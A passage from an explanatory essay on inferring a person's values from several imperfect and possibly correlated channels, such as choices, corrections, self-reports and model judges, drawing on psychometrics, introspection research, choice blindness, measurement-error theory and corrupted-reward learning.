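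With only two levels, the last two conditions both reduce to Hui and Walter's. With three levels, choosing among the four conditions means assuming something about how Ana expresses herself. If the assistant imposed either of the first two on her understated reports, it would rule out her true error rates along with the wrong ones.

Values may also be matters of degree, without a fixed number of levels. In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) prove that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when the distribution of the hidden variable can take a flexible form, because different settings that are arbitrarily close together can produce exactly the same data. The range of settings that fit shrinks very quickly as the number p of observed variables grows, at a rate of exp{−c(log p)²} for some constant c, so they conclude that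 the problem is much less serious in practice than commonly expected. That conclusion applies to models with many observed variables, whereas the calculation for Ana used only three channels.

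## When channels share an error

Suppose Ana likes to think of herself as cultured, and this affects both her corrections and her reports. She leaves the opera on her schedule and tells the assistant she loves it, because doing otherwise would feel like admitting she isn't cultured. As in the symmetric example, she values half of her activities, and her choices are right about 90% of them, her corrections 80% and her reports 70%. Her corrections and reports are both wrong about 12% of activities, compared with 6% if their errors were independent, and both right about 62%, compared with 56%. They therefore give the same answer for 74% of activities, and their agreement rises from 0.24 to 0.48.

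An assistant that doesn't know about the self-image would use the three-channel method as before:

- a² for choices = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.32
- a² for corrections = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.72
- a² for reports = 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.32

The positive roots are about 0.57, 0.85 and 0.57, which put the accuracy of choices at 78%, corrections at 92% and reports at 78%. These accuracies reproduce all three agreements exactly, but three unknowns can usually fit three observed quantities, so the fit is no evidence that the accuracies are right.

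The mistake matters most when Ana's choices contradict the other two channels, which happens for about 17 of the hundred activities. Based on its estimates, the assistant would side with her corrections and reports, giving them a 92% probability of being right. Her choices are actually right for about 64% of these activities.

### A fourth channel detects the error

The assistant can now add Ana's comparisons, counting an activity as a yes if it wins most of its pairings. Suppose these answers are right 75% of the time, so a is 0.5, and their errors are independent of those in the other channels. Four channels can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, the table shows the agreement within one pair multiplied by the agreement within the other.

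| One pair | Agreement | Other pair | Agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and corrections | 0.48 | Reports and comparisons | 0.20 | 0.096 |
| Choices and reports | 0.32 | Corrections and comparisons | 0.30 | 0.096 |
| Choices and comparisons | 0.40 | Corrections and reports | 0.48 | 0.192 |

If all the errors were independent, every product would equal 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.096, because each would contain the same four values of a. The last product is twice that, so some channels must share an error. If only one pair does, it must be one of the two pairs in the last row. An error shared by choices and corrections, for example, would have changed the first product instead.

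With only a hundred activities, the gap between 0.192 and 0.096 could be due to chance. By a standard approximation, it is about 1.6 times its standard error.

### The data do not locate it

More activities would show whether two channels share an error, but not which two. In this example, the self-image explanation is true, so corrections and reports share an error. A rival explanation is that choices and comparisons share one, perhaps because Ana picks whatever is familiar both when accepting offers and when comparing activities.

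Under the familiarity explanation, choices, corrections and reports have independent errors, so the three-channel calculation above gives their accuracies. The agreement between corrections and comparisons then gives a value of 0.30 / 0.85, or about 0.35, for comparisons.

| | Self-image explanation | Familiarity explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of choices | 90% | 78% |
| Accuracy of corrections | 80% | 92% |
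| Accuracy of reports | 70% | 78% |
| Accuracy of comparisons | 75% | 68% |
| Pair that shares an error | Corrections and reports | Choices and comparisons |
| How often that pair is both right | 62% | 58% |
| How often that pair is both wrong | 12% | 12% |

The two explanations predict the same frequency for each of the sixteen possible patterns of answers. Because errors are symmetric and Ana values half of the activities, seven numbers determine all sixteen frequencies. Six are the agreements between pairs of answers, which both explanations match. The seventh is the average product of all four answers, with yes as +1 and no as −1. Under either explanation, errors in choices and comparisons are independent of errors in corrections and reports, so this average is 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.192.

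Each explanation has five unknowns: four accuracies and the size of the shared error. The seven observed quantities should therefore leave two for testing each explanation, but both explanations fit all seven exactly.

Ana's choices and comparisons may favour an activity that her corrections and reports reject. Before seeing the answers, the assistant thinks she is equally likely to value the activity or not. The table gives the probability of this pattern in each case.

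| | If she values it | If she does not | Probability that she values it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-image explanation | 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.0810 | 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.0155 | 0.0810 / 0.0965 = 84% |
| Familiarity explanation | 0.5798 × 0.0757 × 0.2172 = 0.0095 | 0.1202 × 0.9243 × 0.7828 = 0.0870 | 0.0095 / 0.0965 = 10% |

In the upper row, corrections and reports are both wrong with probability 0.12 and both right with probability 0.62. In the lower row, choices and comparisons are both right with probability 0.5798 and both wrong with probability 0.1202. The pattern's total probability is 0.0965 under either explanation. But the assistant should book the activity if one explanation is true and leave it out if the other is.

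To see why the data can't settle the question, we can suppose that every activity has two hidden signs. Choices and comparisons follow the first, with accuracies of 90% and 75%. Corrections and reports follow the second, with accuracies of 92% and 78%. The two signs match for about 85% of activities. This arrangement produces exactly the observed frequencies, but those frequencies don't identify either sign as Ana's values. The first sign could be her values and the second her self-image, or the second could be her values and the first familiarity.

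Her values might also differ somewhat from both signs, in which case each pair would share an error. Such explanations fit just as well, and together they allow any probability from 10% to 84% for the disputed activity.

An assumption about a particular pair of channels would settle the question. If the assistant knew that the errors in choices and comparisons were independent, it could rule out the familiarity explanation and recover the true accuracies. Agreement between a fifth channel and some of the others would not be enough. If the fifth channel mostly agreed with choices and comparisons, for example, familiarity might be influencing it too.

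### When every channel follows approval

The check on products fails completely if all the channels follow the same thing and it differs from the person's values. Suppose Ana's friends approve of half the activities, and their approval or disapproval matches her values for 70% of all the activities. All four channels follow the friends' approval, with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 75%, and their errors in matching it are independent.

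The agreements are now exactly what they would be if the channels followed her values with independent errors. All three products are 0.096, so the assistant has no sign that anything is wrong. But the accuracies it calculates are accuracies about her friends' approval:

| Channel | Accuracy the assistant calculates | Accuracy about Ana's values |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 90% | 66% |
| Corrections | 80% | 62% |
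| Reports | 70% | 58% |
| Comparisons | 75% | 60% |

Every channel here already does better than chance, so assuming that they do doesn't help. Adding more channels of the same kind makes the assistant more confident but doesn't correct the shared error. With enough of them, it would identify almost perfectly which activities her friends approve of, treat those as the ones she values, and be wrong about thirty of the hundred activities.

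### Convergent validity and method variance

Psychologists face this problem when they measure a trait such as honesty or intelligence with several imperfect tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) set out a classic approach. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with independent measures of the same trait. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the method of measurement rather than the trait. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait, or because some people tick "yes" to everything.

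Campbell and Fiske regard independence between methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods, such as the same test given twice, shows reliability, while validity requires agreement between very different methods. They therefore recommend measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits, ideally even when the different traits are measured by the same method.

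Published data often failed these tests. In a 1934 study of school children, classmates rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and the researchers assessed these traits with a word-association test. Correlations between different traits in the classmates' ratings ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, while correlations between the two methods for the same trait ranged only from 0.10 to 0.16. The classmates' ratings were consistent across traits mostly because they came from the same method.

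A study by Burwen and Campbell shows how this can mislead a researcher who uses one method. Campbell and Fiske found no evidence of a general attitude to authority when they compared the study's interviews with a checklist of descriptive traits. The interviews alone seem to support the idea, because the 57 people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at 0.64. But the interview and checklist measures of the same attitude correlated at 0.40 for fathers and −0.10 for bosses.

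Ana's assistant could borrow the design by asking about a second property of each activity, such as whether her friends would admire it. If the activities she said she enjoyed were mostly the ones she said her friends would admire, and her choices showed no such link, her reports would look suspect. But she might really enjoy what her friends admire, and her choices might be the channel with the error.

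### Separating the trait from the method

Turning this comparison into an estimate of how much each score owes to the trait and how much to the method is difficult. Suppose each score is the sum of a trait part, a method part and random noise, with the same shares in every measure. The same trait measured by different methods correlates at 0.50, different traits measured by the same method correlate at 0.40, and different traits measured by different methods correlate at 0.30. At least two accounts fit:

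| Account | Share of variance from trait | Share from method | Correlation between traits | Correlation between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods are unrelated | 50% | 10% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Traits are unrelated | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0.75 |

In the upper row, 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.10 gives the 0.40 for different traits measured by the same method. In the lower row, that 0.40 comes entirely from the method. Intermediate accounts fit as well. As long as the shares are equal across measures, adding more traits or methods does not show which account is correct, because one can always move some variance from trait to method and adjust the correlations to compensate. Unequal shares can make it possible to tell the accounts apart, but if the shares are nearly equal, small chance variations in the data will greatly affect the estimates.

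Campbell and Fiske wrote that taking a correlation between methods at face value requires the "fortunate coincidence" that both the traits and the methods are independent. They thought that in practice one could perhaps hope only for relative validity, which is evidence that measures share something specific to the trait beyond what the methods have in common. In the example, the correlation across methods is 0.20 higher for the same trait than for different traits under both accounts. This difference helps show whether a test measures anything distinctive, but it doesn't give the accuracies that Ana's assistant needs.

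Researchers are still working on the problem. In an article accepted in October 2025, Marsh and colleagues extend Campbell and Fiske's framework and note that it is particularly difficult to establish convergent validity and the distinctness of traits at the same time.

One of Campbell and Fiske's examples resembles the case in which all of Ana's channels follow approval. In it, a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge used both verbal and pictorial questions. The psychologist Vernon estimated that a single general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation in scores. That factor might reflect real competence, for example from workshop experience. It might also reflect features all the questions shared, such as their multiple-choice format, or differences in how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could interpret the factor without more varied methods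 and more independent traits.

They also point out that whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A tendency to describe oneself in socially desirable terms is a nuisance in a test of honesty, but it is the trait of interest to a psychologist who studies it. For Ana, this is the choice between the two hidden signs.

### How well self-descriptions agree with other evidence

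Campbell and Fiske's best data came from 124 first-year clinical psychology students. After living and working together for six days, the students rated themselves and three teammates on 22 traits, and staff also rated the students. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46 for assertiveness, 0.15 for worrying and −0.07 for self-centredness. Staff and teammates' ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.71, 0.41 and 0.30 for the same traits.

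Campbell and Fiske give several reasons for this. The staff ratings and the teammates' ratings each pooled three people's opinions, which reduces individual biases, and both described the student from the outside. The students also tended to rate themselves favourably. But the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own. Campbell and Fiske presumed that this had little influence because the staff had so much other evidence. They still treated self-ratings and teammates' ratings as the safest comparison. Ana's assistant could create the same kind of dependence by showing her the answers from last week while she edits this week's schedule.

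The study does not support dismissing self-reports. Thirteen of the 22 traits showed clear validity in all three comparisons between groups of raters. Campbell and Fiske found that self-descriptions, when they could be interpreted at all, could be taken as literally as teammates' descriptions.

### Reports that share the same wrong theory

People's explanations of their own behaviour are a more doubtful source. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people often explain a choice by applying a general theory of what usually causes such choices, without observing what caused this one. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned a pair's position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, almost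 all denied that it had mattered.

Other people's opinions may not correct such mistakes, because other people hold the same theories. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file and judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The women then said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. A separate group, who had not read the file, predicted these influences. Varying the facts allowed the researchers to compare both sets of answers with the real effects.

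| Judgement | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The figures are correlations. For three of the four judgements, participants and observers agreed closely, but neither group's answers tracked the real effects. Both groups were right about intelligence, where there is a widely known and fairly accurate theory of what should matter. If the assistant asked Ana why she refused the swim and then asked her sister, they might agree only because they share the same idea of why people avoid lakes.

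Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the ones near zero are imprecise. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants'. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review was selective and that their results could reflect what participants thought the experimenters expected. It also objects to treating the similarity between participants and observers as evidence that people lack access to their own thinking. This objection matters less here, because two sources can share an error whether or not either has privileged access to the truth. The results also concern reports of causes, so they do not show that Ana is wrong when she says she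 enjoys swimming.

Nisbett and Wilson's study of the halo effect shows one influence distorting several answers. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and a majority who saw the cold version found them irritating. Anyone who treated the ratings as three independent opinions would have counted the effect of his warmth three times. The students denied that how much they liked the teacher overall had influenced their ratings. Those who saw the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

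### Choice blindness

An error in one channel can also cause an error in another. Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of fifteen trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. This failure to notice a switched choice is called choice blindness. Some participants gave reasons that mentioned features found only on the rejected face.

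According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, later studies replicated the result with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones did not differ significantly in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that, within seconds of the swap, people may even show an increased preference for the option they had rejected.

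If Ana behaves in the same way, the assistant should be careful about asking her to explain its records. Suppose a software fault records that she chose the opera when she actually chose the choir. If the assistant then asks why she chose the opera, she may give a reason, and she may become more likely to choose it next time. Her report and her later choice would both seem to confirm the faulty record.

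*The right face at the wrong place*, by the group that discovered choice blindness, presents it as a challenge to models in which the brain compares intentions with outcomes. But some people who don't object to a swap have noticed it. For *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment in which participants had five seconds to look at each result before explaining it. They also measured pupil size, which increases with surprise, and later asked participants to pick out the swapped trials from a sheet.

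In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, with eight swaps each. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time but identified 84% afterwards. Only ten people objected to the first swap, though 31 later identified it. Ten participants never objected to any swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not participants objected.

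The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of faces, and its 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time. They later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, compared with 83% for the colour photographs. Combining the two experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report. That estimate depends on what participants remembered later, so it can miss swaps they noticed but forgot, and it can count lucky guesses. Real blindness could also explain more of the unreported swaps for faces than for colour photographs. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that people may have different reasons for staying silent when an experimenter uses a card trick.

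If they are right, people know more about their own choices than the original experiment suggested, but their reports are no more independent of the record. Someone who notices an error but thinks it is part of the procedure may accept it and explain it. Ana could easily do the same with a wrong booking, leaving it on her schedule and giving the assistant a reason for it. Her corrections and reports would then share an error even though she knew she had chosen the choir.

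### Choosing and pricing

Preference reversals show that two channels can disagree systematically, and that finding the cause requires an assumption. In a typical case, a person chooses a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a long shot at a large one, but asks a higher price to sell the long shot. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) added a third measure, a choice between each bet and a fixed sum of money.

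Suppose Ana prefers a 90% chance of $12 to a 10% chance of $100, but prices the first bet at $9 and the second at $14. The researcher has her choose between each bet in turn and an amount between the two prices, say $11.

| What Ana chooses | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| $11 over the long shot | She priced the long shot too high |
| The likely bet over $11 | She priced the likely bet too low |
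| The long shot over $11, and $11 over the likely bet | Her choices go round in a circle |

The first two results can occur together. The last would mean that her choices are circular, since she prefers the likely bet to the long shot, the long shot to $11, and $11 to the likely bet. Tversky and colleagues found that reversals happen mainly because people overprice the long shot. This counts against regret theory, which can explain reversals by circular choices.

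The additional choices show that the inconsistency is mainly between Ana's choices and her prices. But calling it overpricing assumes that her choices are the standard. Someone who trusted prices more could say that Ana undervalues long shots whenever she chooses, whether the alternative is another bet or cash. The third measure is itself a choice, so it may share whatever bias affects the first.

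Tversky and colleagues support their reading with a psychological explanation called scale compatibility. A price is an amount of money, so people give more weight to the prize, which is also an amount of money, when they set a price than when they choose. Tversky and colleagues use the same idea to explain a reversal in preferences about time. This gives a reason to blame pricing, but the reason comes from a theory of how people answer questions. The theory also suggests that the assistant would gain little by asking Ana about money in several ways. She could give too much weight to the same thing when stating the most she would pay for an opera ticket and the least she would accept for one, so her two answers could agree with each other more than either agreed with her values.

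### Language models as additional judges

The assistant could also use several language models to assess, from Ana's record, whether she values each activity. This seems an easy way to add channels, but the models would probably share errors. They would all use the same choices, corrections and reports, so a misleading record could mislead all of them. They may also have learned the same assumptions from much of the same text, for example that people who say they love opera want to go to it.

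Suppose three model judges are each right about 80% of activities. If their errors were independent, any two would give the same answer 68% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, each pair's agreement score (the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement) is 0.80, and the three-channel method gives a² = 0.80 × 0.80 / 0.80 = 0.80. The assistant would put every judge's accuracy at about 95%. Adding more judges with the same shared errors would not lower the estimate, and all the products of paired agreements would be equal, so the four-channel check would not detect the shared errors.

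Different instructions or models might reduce the shared error, but disagreement among judges does not show that their errors are independent. Judges that all misread the opera the same way could still differ at random about karaoke. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, several models reading the same record are closer to one method applied repeatedly than to several methods, so their agreement is mainly evidence of reliability.

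## What a trusted reference channel adds

When all four of Ana's channels follow her friends' approval, comparing the channels cannot reveal the mistake, but a source that the assistant had separate grounds to trust could. The bacterial culture was such a source for Hui and Walter's tuberculosis tests, since it showed how often each skin test missed a confirmed case. A trusted reference channel is one whose bias model the assistant takes as known, wholly or in part, and uses to calibrate the others. The assistant might trust it about every activity, only about some, or only on average. Or it might trust no particular channel but assume that only a few are corrupt.

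### A bias model known for every activity

Suppose Ana has tried all hundred activities, and the assistant knows that what she says straight after trying one is always right. Her reports then give all hundred signs, so the other channels add nothing about her values, but the assistant can learn how those channels go wrong. It might find that, among the activities she values, she refused eleven of the twelve that start unpleasantly but only one of the rest. That pattern would reveal her dread of cold water, which an average error rate would hide.

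Knowing one bias model also prevents relabelling. If the assistant knows the reports' bias model b, it can rule out every map g for which b ∘ g⁻¹ differs from b. If different values always produce different reports, the only g left is the identity. All four channels depend on the same R, so fixing R through the reports also fixes it for the other three.

The person does not have to be accurate or rational. If the assistant knew that Ana always said the opposite of the truth, her reports would be just as useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case where a known bias is more informative than rationality. A person can go for either of two rewards, but only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole in either case, so her move does not reveal which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

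But the channel has to be informative. Knowing that Ana says yes to everything cultured does not turn her "yes" to the opera into evidence, and random errors would still leave some signs uncertain.

This is the strongest form of trust and the hardest to defend, because it requires a complete bias model for one channel. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone can supply such a model outside very narrow domains.

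### A bias model known for some activities

Suppose instead that Ana has tried only twenty of the hundred activities, and that the assistant trusts what she said straight after each trial. It can check her earlier answers against these verdicts. Before the trials she had said yes to ten of the twenty and no to the other ten, and each group contained one mistake. The assistant concludes that her ordinary reports are 90% accurate and applies that figure to the eighty activities she has not tried.

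The last step relies on the transfer assumption, that a bias measured on some items or situations is the same on the rest. Without it, the trials determine twenty signs, and the other eighty could have any of 2^80 patterns.

The assumption fails if Ana overstates how much she values an activity only when it is morally loaded, such as serving at a food bank or visiting a lonely neighbour. Suppose that twenty of the eighty activities are like this, and that none of the trials were. She values eight of the twenty but says yes to all of them. The assistant books all twenty and expects about eighteen to be right, for a score of +16. The real score is 8 − 12 = −4, so the assistant would have done better to book none of them.

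Another channel might reveal that something is wrong. If the trials also showed that her choices are 80% accurate, the assistant would expect choices and reports to agree on about fifteen of the twenty morally loaded activities. If her choices are still 80% accurate on those activities, the two channels will agree on only about nine. As before, the disagreement would not show which channel had changed, and a bias that affected both might produce no disagreement.

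Picking the twenty trial activities at random would help, because the sample would include four morally loaded activities on average and would miss them all less than 1% of the time. The sample's average error rate would then be a fair estimate for the remaining activities, without any assumption about Ana's psychology. This only works if a trustworthy reference is available for every activity drawn. An afternoon is long enough for Ana to try swimming, but not raising a puppy. And if she flatters herself about the food bank before going, she may also do so afterward. The most trustworthy references are often for activities she had little reason to deceive anyone about.

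### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of calibration on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They wanted a learner that would discover people's biases from data. One of their examples is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student is rational could infer that he likes losing sleep over deadlines he then misses.

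Their transfer assumption is that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this very strong, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. It also doesn't rule out total reversal, so they further assumed either that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The simulated people moved through random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, misjudged the risk of slipping, or discounted the future hyperbolically, and each type also had a noisy version. The learner represented the person's planning method as a neural network. When it was given the rewards for 7,000 tasks, it first adjusted the network until it reproduced the person's behaviour on them. It then kept the network fixed and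 adjusted the rewards of another 1,000 tasks until the network's predictions matched the person's behaviour on those tasks. When it was given no rewards, it first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues measured how much true reward an optimal planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. These are averages over all twelve types of person:

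| What the learner relied on | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| A near-rational starting point, then adjustment | 86.4% |
| A fixed assumption of noisy optimality | 79.7% |
| A fixed assumption of perfect optimality | 67.0% |
| Joint learning with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows the impossibility result in an experiment. The learner without a starting point predicted the optimal person's moves in new grids 72% of the time, better than the learner with known rewards (62%) or the one with a near-rational starting point (64%). But the rewards it inferred were almost useless. They scored 2.6% for every type of person, as one would expect if they barely depended on the person being observed.

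Known rewards helped most with noisy people who discounted hyperbolically and did not foresee their own temptations. For them the learner reached 98.5%, compared with 75.8% when it started by assuming that people are nearly rational. That assumption could also lead the learner to misjudge Ana, because the smallest change that explains why she avoids the lake may be to lower the estimated value of swimming and leave the model of her planning alone.

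Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network as the planner. Their figures support this for the six types of people without noise, where an exact planner that assumed near-optimality always did better than the network with known rewards (98% to 87% for the optimal person, for example). With noisy people, the exact planner sometimes did far worse, falling to 9% in two cases, and it averaged 72% overall. Shah and colleagues suggested a middle course between learning everything from data and building in biases psychologists have already described. Learning from known rewards, like Ghosal and colleagues' later calibration of noise levels, depends on people making the same errors with assigned goals as with their own.

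### A noisy but unbiased reference

A reference can also be useful if it is right only on average. Suppose that values are now a matter of degree, and let V be the value of an activity to Ana, measured in points above or below her average. After trying an activity she rates it, and the rating is V plus an error that depends on her mood and the weather. The errors average zero at every level of V. The assistant also records how many hours she adds to or removes from each activity when she corrects her schedule, and how many times a month she chooses it. These two channels may be biased:

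- rating = V + error
- correction = b × V + error
- choice = c × V + error

The slopes b and c show how strongly each channel responds to value. If the three errors are independent of each other and of V, the covariance between two channels (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) is the product of their slopes and the variance of V. Suppose the assistant finds these covariances across a very large number of activities:

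- ratings and corrections: b × Var(V) = 2
- ratings and choices: c × Var(V) = 8
- corrections and choices: b × c × Var(V) = 4

Dividing the third by the second gives b = 0.5, and dividing the third by the first gives c = 2. The variance of her values is then 2 × 8 / 4 = 4. Each extra point of value leads Ana to add half an hour to her schedule and go two more times a month.

If the slope of the ratings is also unknown, only ratios remain. All three rows below produce the same covariances.

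| Slope of ratings | Slope of corrections | Slope of choices | Variance of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −2 | 4 |

The second row changes only the unit of value, but the third reverses every preference. If we assume that ratings do better than chance, we can rule out the third row but still can't determine the unit.

An unbiased reference also fixes the zero point, which determines which activities to book. Suppose the average rating is +1. If the ratings are unbiased, the average activity is worth +1 to Ana. If politeness adds two points to every rating, the average activity is worth −1, but all the covariances are the same. An assistant unaware of the politeness would book activities with true values between −2 and 0. If her values follow a normal distribution, about 38% of activities fall in that range.

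The trusted channel need not be the most informative one. Suppose the variances of Ana's ratings, corrections and choices are 8, 2 and 20. Subtracting the part that comes from her values leaves error variances of 4, 1 and 4. Choices respond twice as strongly to value as ratings do, with the same amount of error, so each choice record carries four times as much information as a rating. Suppose also that for the lake swim, Ana's rating is −1, her correction +1 and her choice +5, all relative to her average. Assuming normal distributions, the assistant would put the chance that the swim is worth more than average to her at 36% from the rating alone and 98% from all three records. It overrules the reference rating for this activity using slopes it could calculate only because it trusted those ratings on average.

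Even with trusted ratings, the method needs the channels' errors to be independent. If Ana's self-image affected both her ratings and her corrections, and raised their covariance from 2 to 3, the same formulas would give a slope of 1.33 for choices and a variance of 6 for her values. The estimated error variance would be 2 instead of 4 for ratings, and about 9.3 instead of 4 for choices. The assistant would then trust the ratings too much and the choices too little. The method also assumes that each channel has the same slope for all activities, so it too relies on a transfer assumption.

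### The general theorem and its normalisation

Straight lines are not essential. Hu and Schennach (2008), in *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models*, proved a general result for errors whose size and shape may depend on the true value. In terms of Ana's channels, its main conditions are:

1. Once the true value is given, the three channels' errors are independent.
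2. The ratings and one other channel are informative enough that different distributions of her values could not produce the same distribution of data.
3. Any two different values lead to different distributions of answers in the remaining channel.
4. At every true value, some known measure of the centre of her ratings, such as their mean, median or mode, equals that value.

Given these conditions and some technical ones, unlimited data determine the distribution of her values and every channel's error pattern. The other two channels can be biased in any way the conditions allow. Yes-or-no answers cannot meet condition 2 if values vary continuously, because many distributions of values would produce the same percentage of yes answers.

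The proof works by finding eigenvalues, and the earlier example with two levels of value can show how. Ana's choices were right 90% of the time, her corrections 80% and her reports 70%. The left half of the table gives the percentage of all activities with each combination of report and correction. The right half counts only the activities that she also takes up when offered.

| | All: correction yes | All: correction no | Taken up: correction yes | Taken up: correction no |
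|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report yes | 31 | 19 | 25.5 | 7.5 |
| Report no | 19 | 31 | 11.5 | 5.5 |

If each half is treated as a matrix, multiplying the right half by the inverse of the left cancels everything that depends on corrections and gives a matrix with rows (1.08, −0.42) and (0.42, −0.08). Multiplying this matrix by the column (0.7, 0.3) gives 0.9 times that column, and multiplying it by (0.3, 0.7) gives 0.1 times that column, so the two columns are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1. Each eigenvector and its eigenvalue describe a hidden group of activities. Ana says yes to 70% of the first group and takes up 90% of it, and she says yes to 30% of the second and takes up 10%.

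The matrix doesn't show which group she values. Hu and Schennach use condition 4, their normalisation, to attach each eigenvector to a true value, because the other conditions determine her values only up to relabelling. Here the assistant could assume that her most common report about each group is correct, which would mean she values the group with 70% yes answers.

The choice of mean, median or mode can therefore change the result. Suppose that when an activity is worth 5 points to Ana, she rates it 5 in 60% of cases and 10 in the other 40%, because she gets carried away. The mode and the median are 5, but the mean is 7. An assistant that relied on the mean would overvalue these activities by two points, and more data would not correct the error.

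### A limit on the number of corrupt sources

The assistant may have no reason to trust any particular source but good reason to think few are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues study this case for an agent that moves between states and observes rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower distorts the robot's sensor, all the robot's evidence about the shower comes from the distorted sensor. Feedback is decoupled if the agent can learn about one state while it is in another, for example from stories, from a person's actions or from an occasional careful evaluation.

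Call a state an observer of a given reward if the agent can observe that reward from it. Everitt and colleagues assume that a set of safe states, which may be empty, is never corrupt, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. An uncorrupted state gives either the true reward or no answer. If the agent can travel between all the states, it can learn the whole reward function in finite expected time, provided that every state's reward has either at least one safe observer or more than 2q observers. The agent can rely on a safe observer directly. Without one, it can take a majority vote, because at most q observers are wrong and at least q + 1 agree on the true reward.

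For Ana, the observers could be the places where the assistant asks her about activities. If at most one place distorts her answers, three places are enough for any activity. If up to two might, the assistant needs five, because with four, two distorted answers could tie with two true ones.

Fewer observers can be enough if they agree. Suppose the assistant asks her about both the choir and the swim at choir practice, then asks again at the lake, and at most one of these places distorts her answers. If she says in both places that she values only the swim, that must be true, because otherwise both places would be distorting her answers. If she would talk about the choir only at choir practice and about the swim only at the lake, the same answers would leave open three of the four possible combinations of whether she values each.

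A limit on corruption may achieve little without decoupling. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments in which the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt and tries to allow for this. With a hundred risky states, the agent can still end up staying indefinitely in one worth 0.01 when another is worth 1.

The assumption suits faulty sensors, because a fault depends on where the agent is and not on which state it is evaluating. Ana's errors often depend on what she is evaluating. Her wish to seem cultured affects what she says about the opera wherever the assistant asks, so her answers may be corrupt everywhere. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors from irrational people probably need different assumptions.

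Counting channels instead of places does not solve the problem, because a channel that is wrong about even one activity counts as corrupt, and all four of Ana's channels make mistakes. A looser assumption, that at most one channel is wrong about any given activity, would still make the majority right. With the earlier accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 75% and independent errors, it would hold for about 80 of the hundred activities. About 17 others would end in a tie, which would at least show the assistant that the assumption had failed. For the remaining 3, most or all of the channels would be wrong, and the assistant would accept the wrong sign without warning.

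### Informed shoppers

Economists often look for a reference among people who make the same choice with more knowledge. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold a pack of 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and its own brand, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, for $1.99. People who buy Bayer may value something about the brand, or they may be mistaken about what it does.

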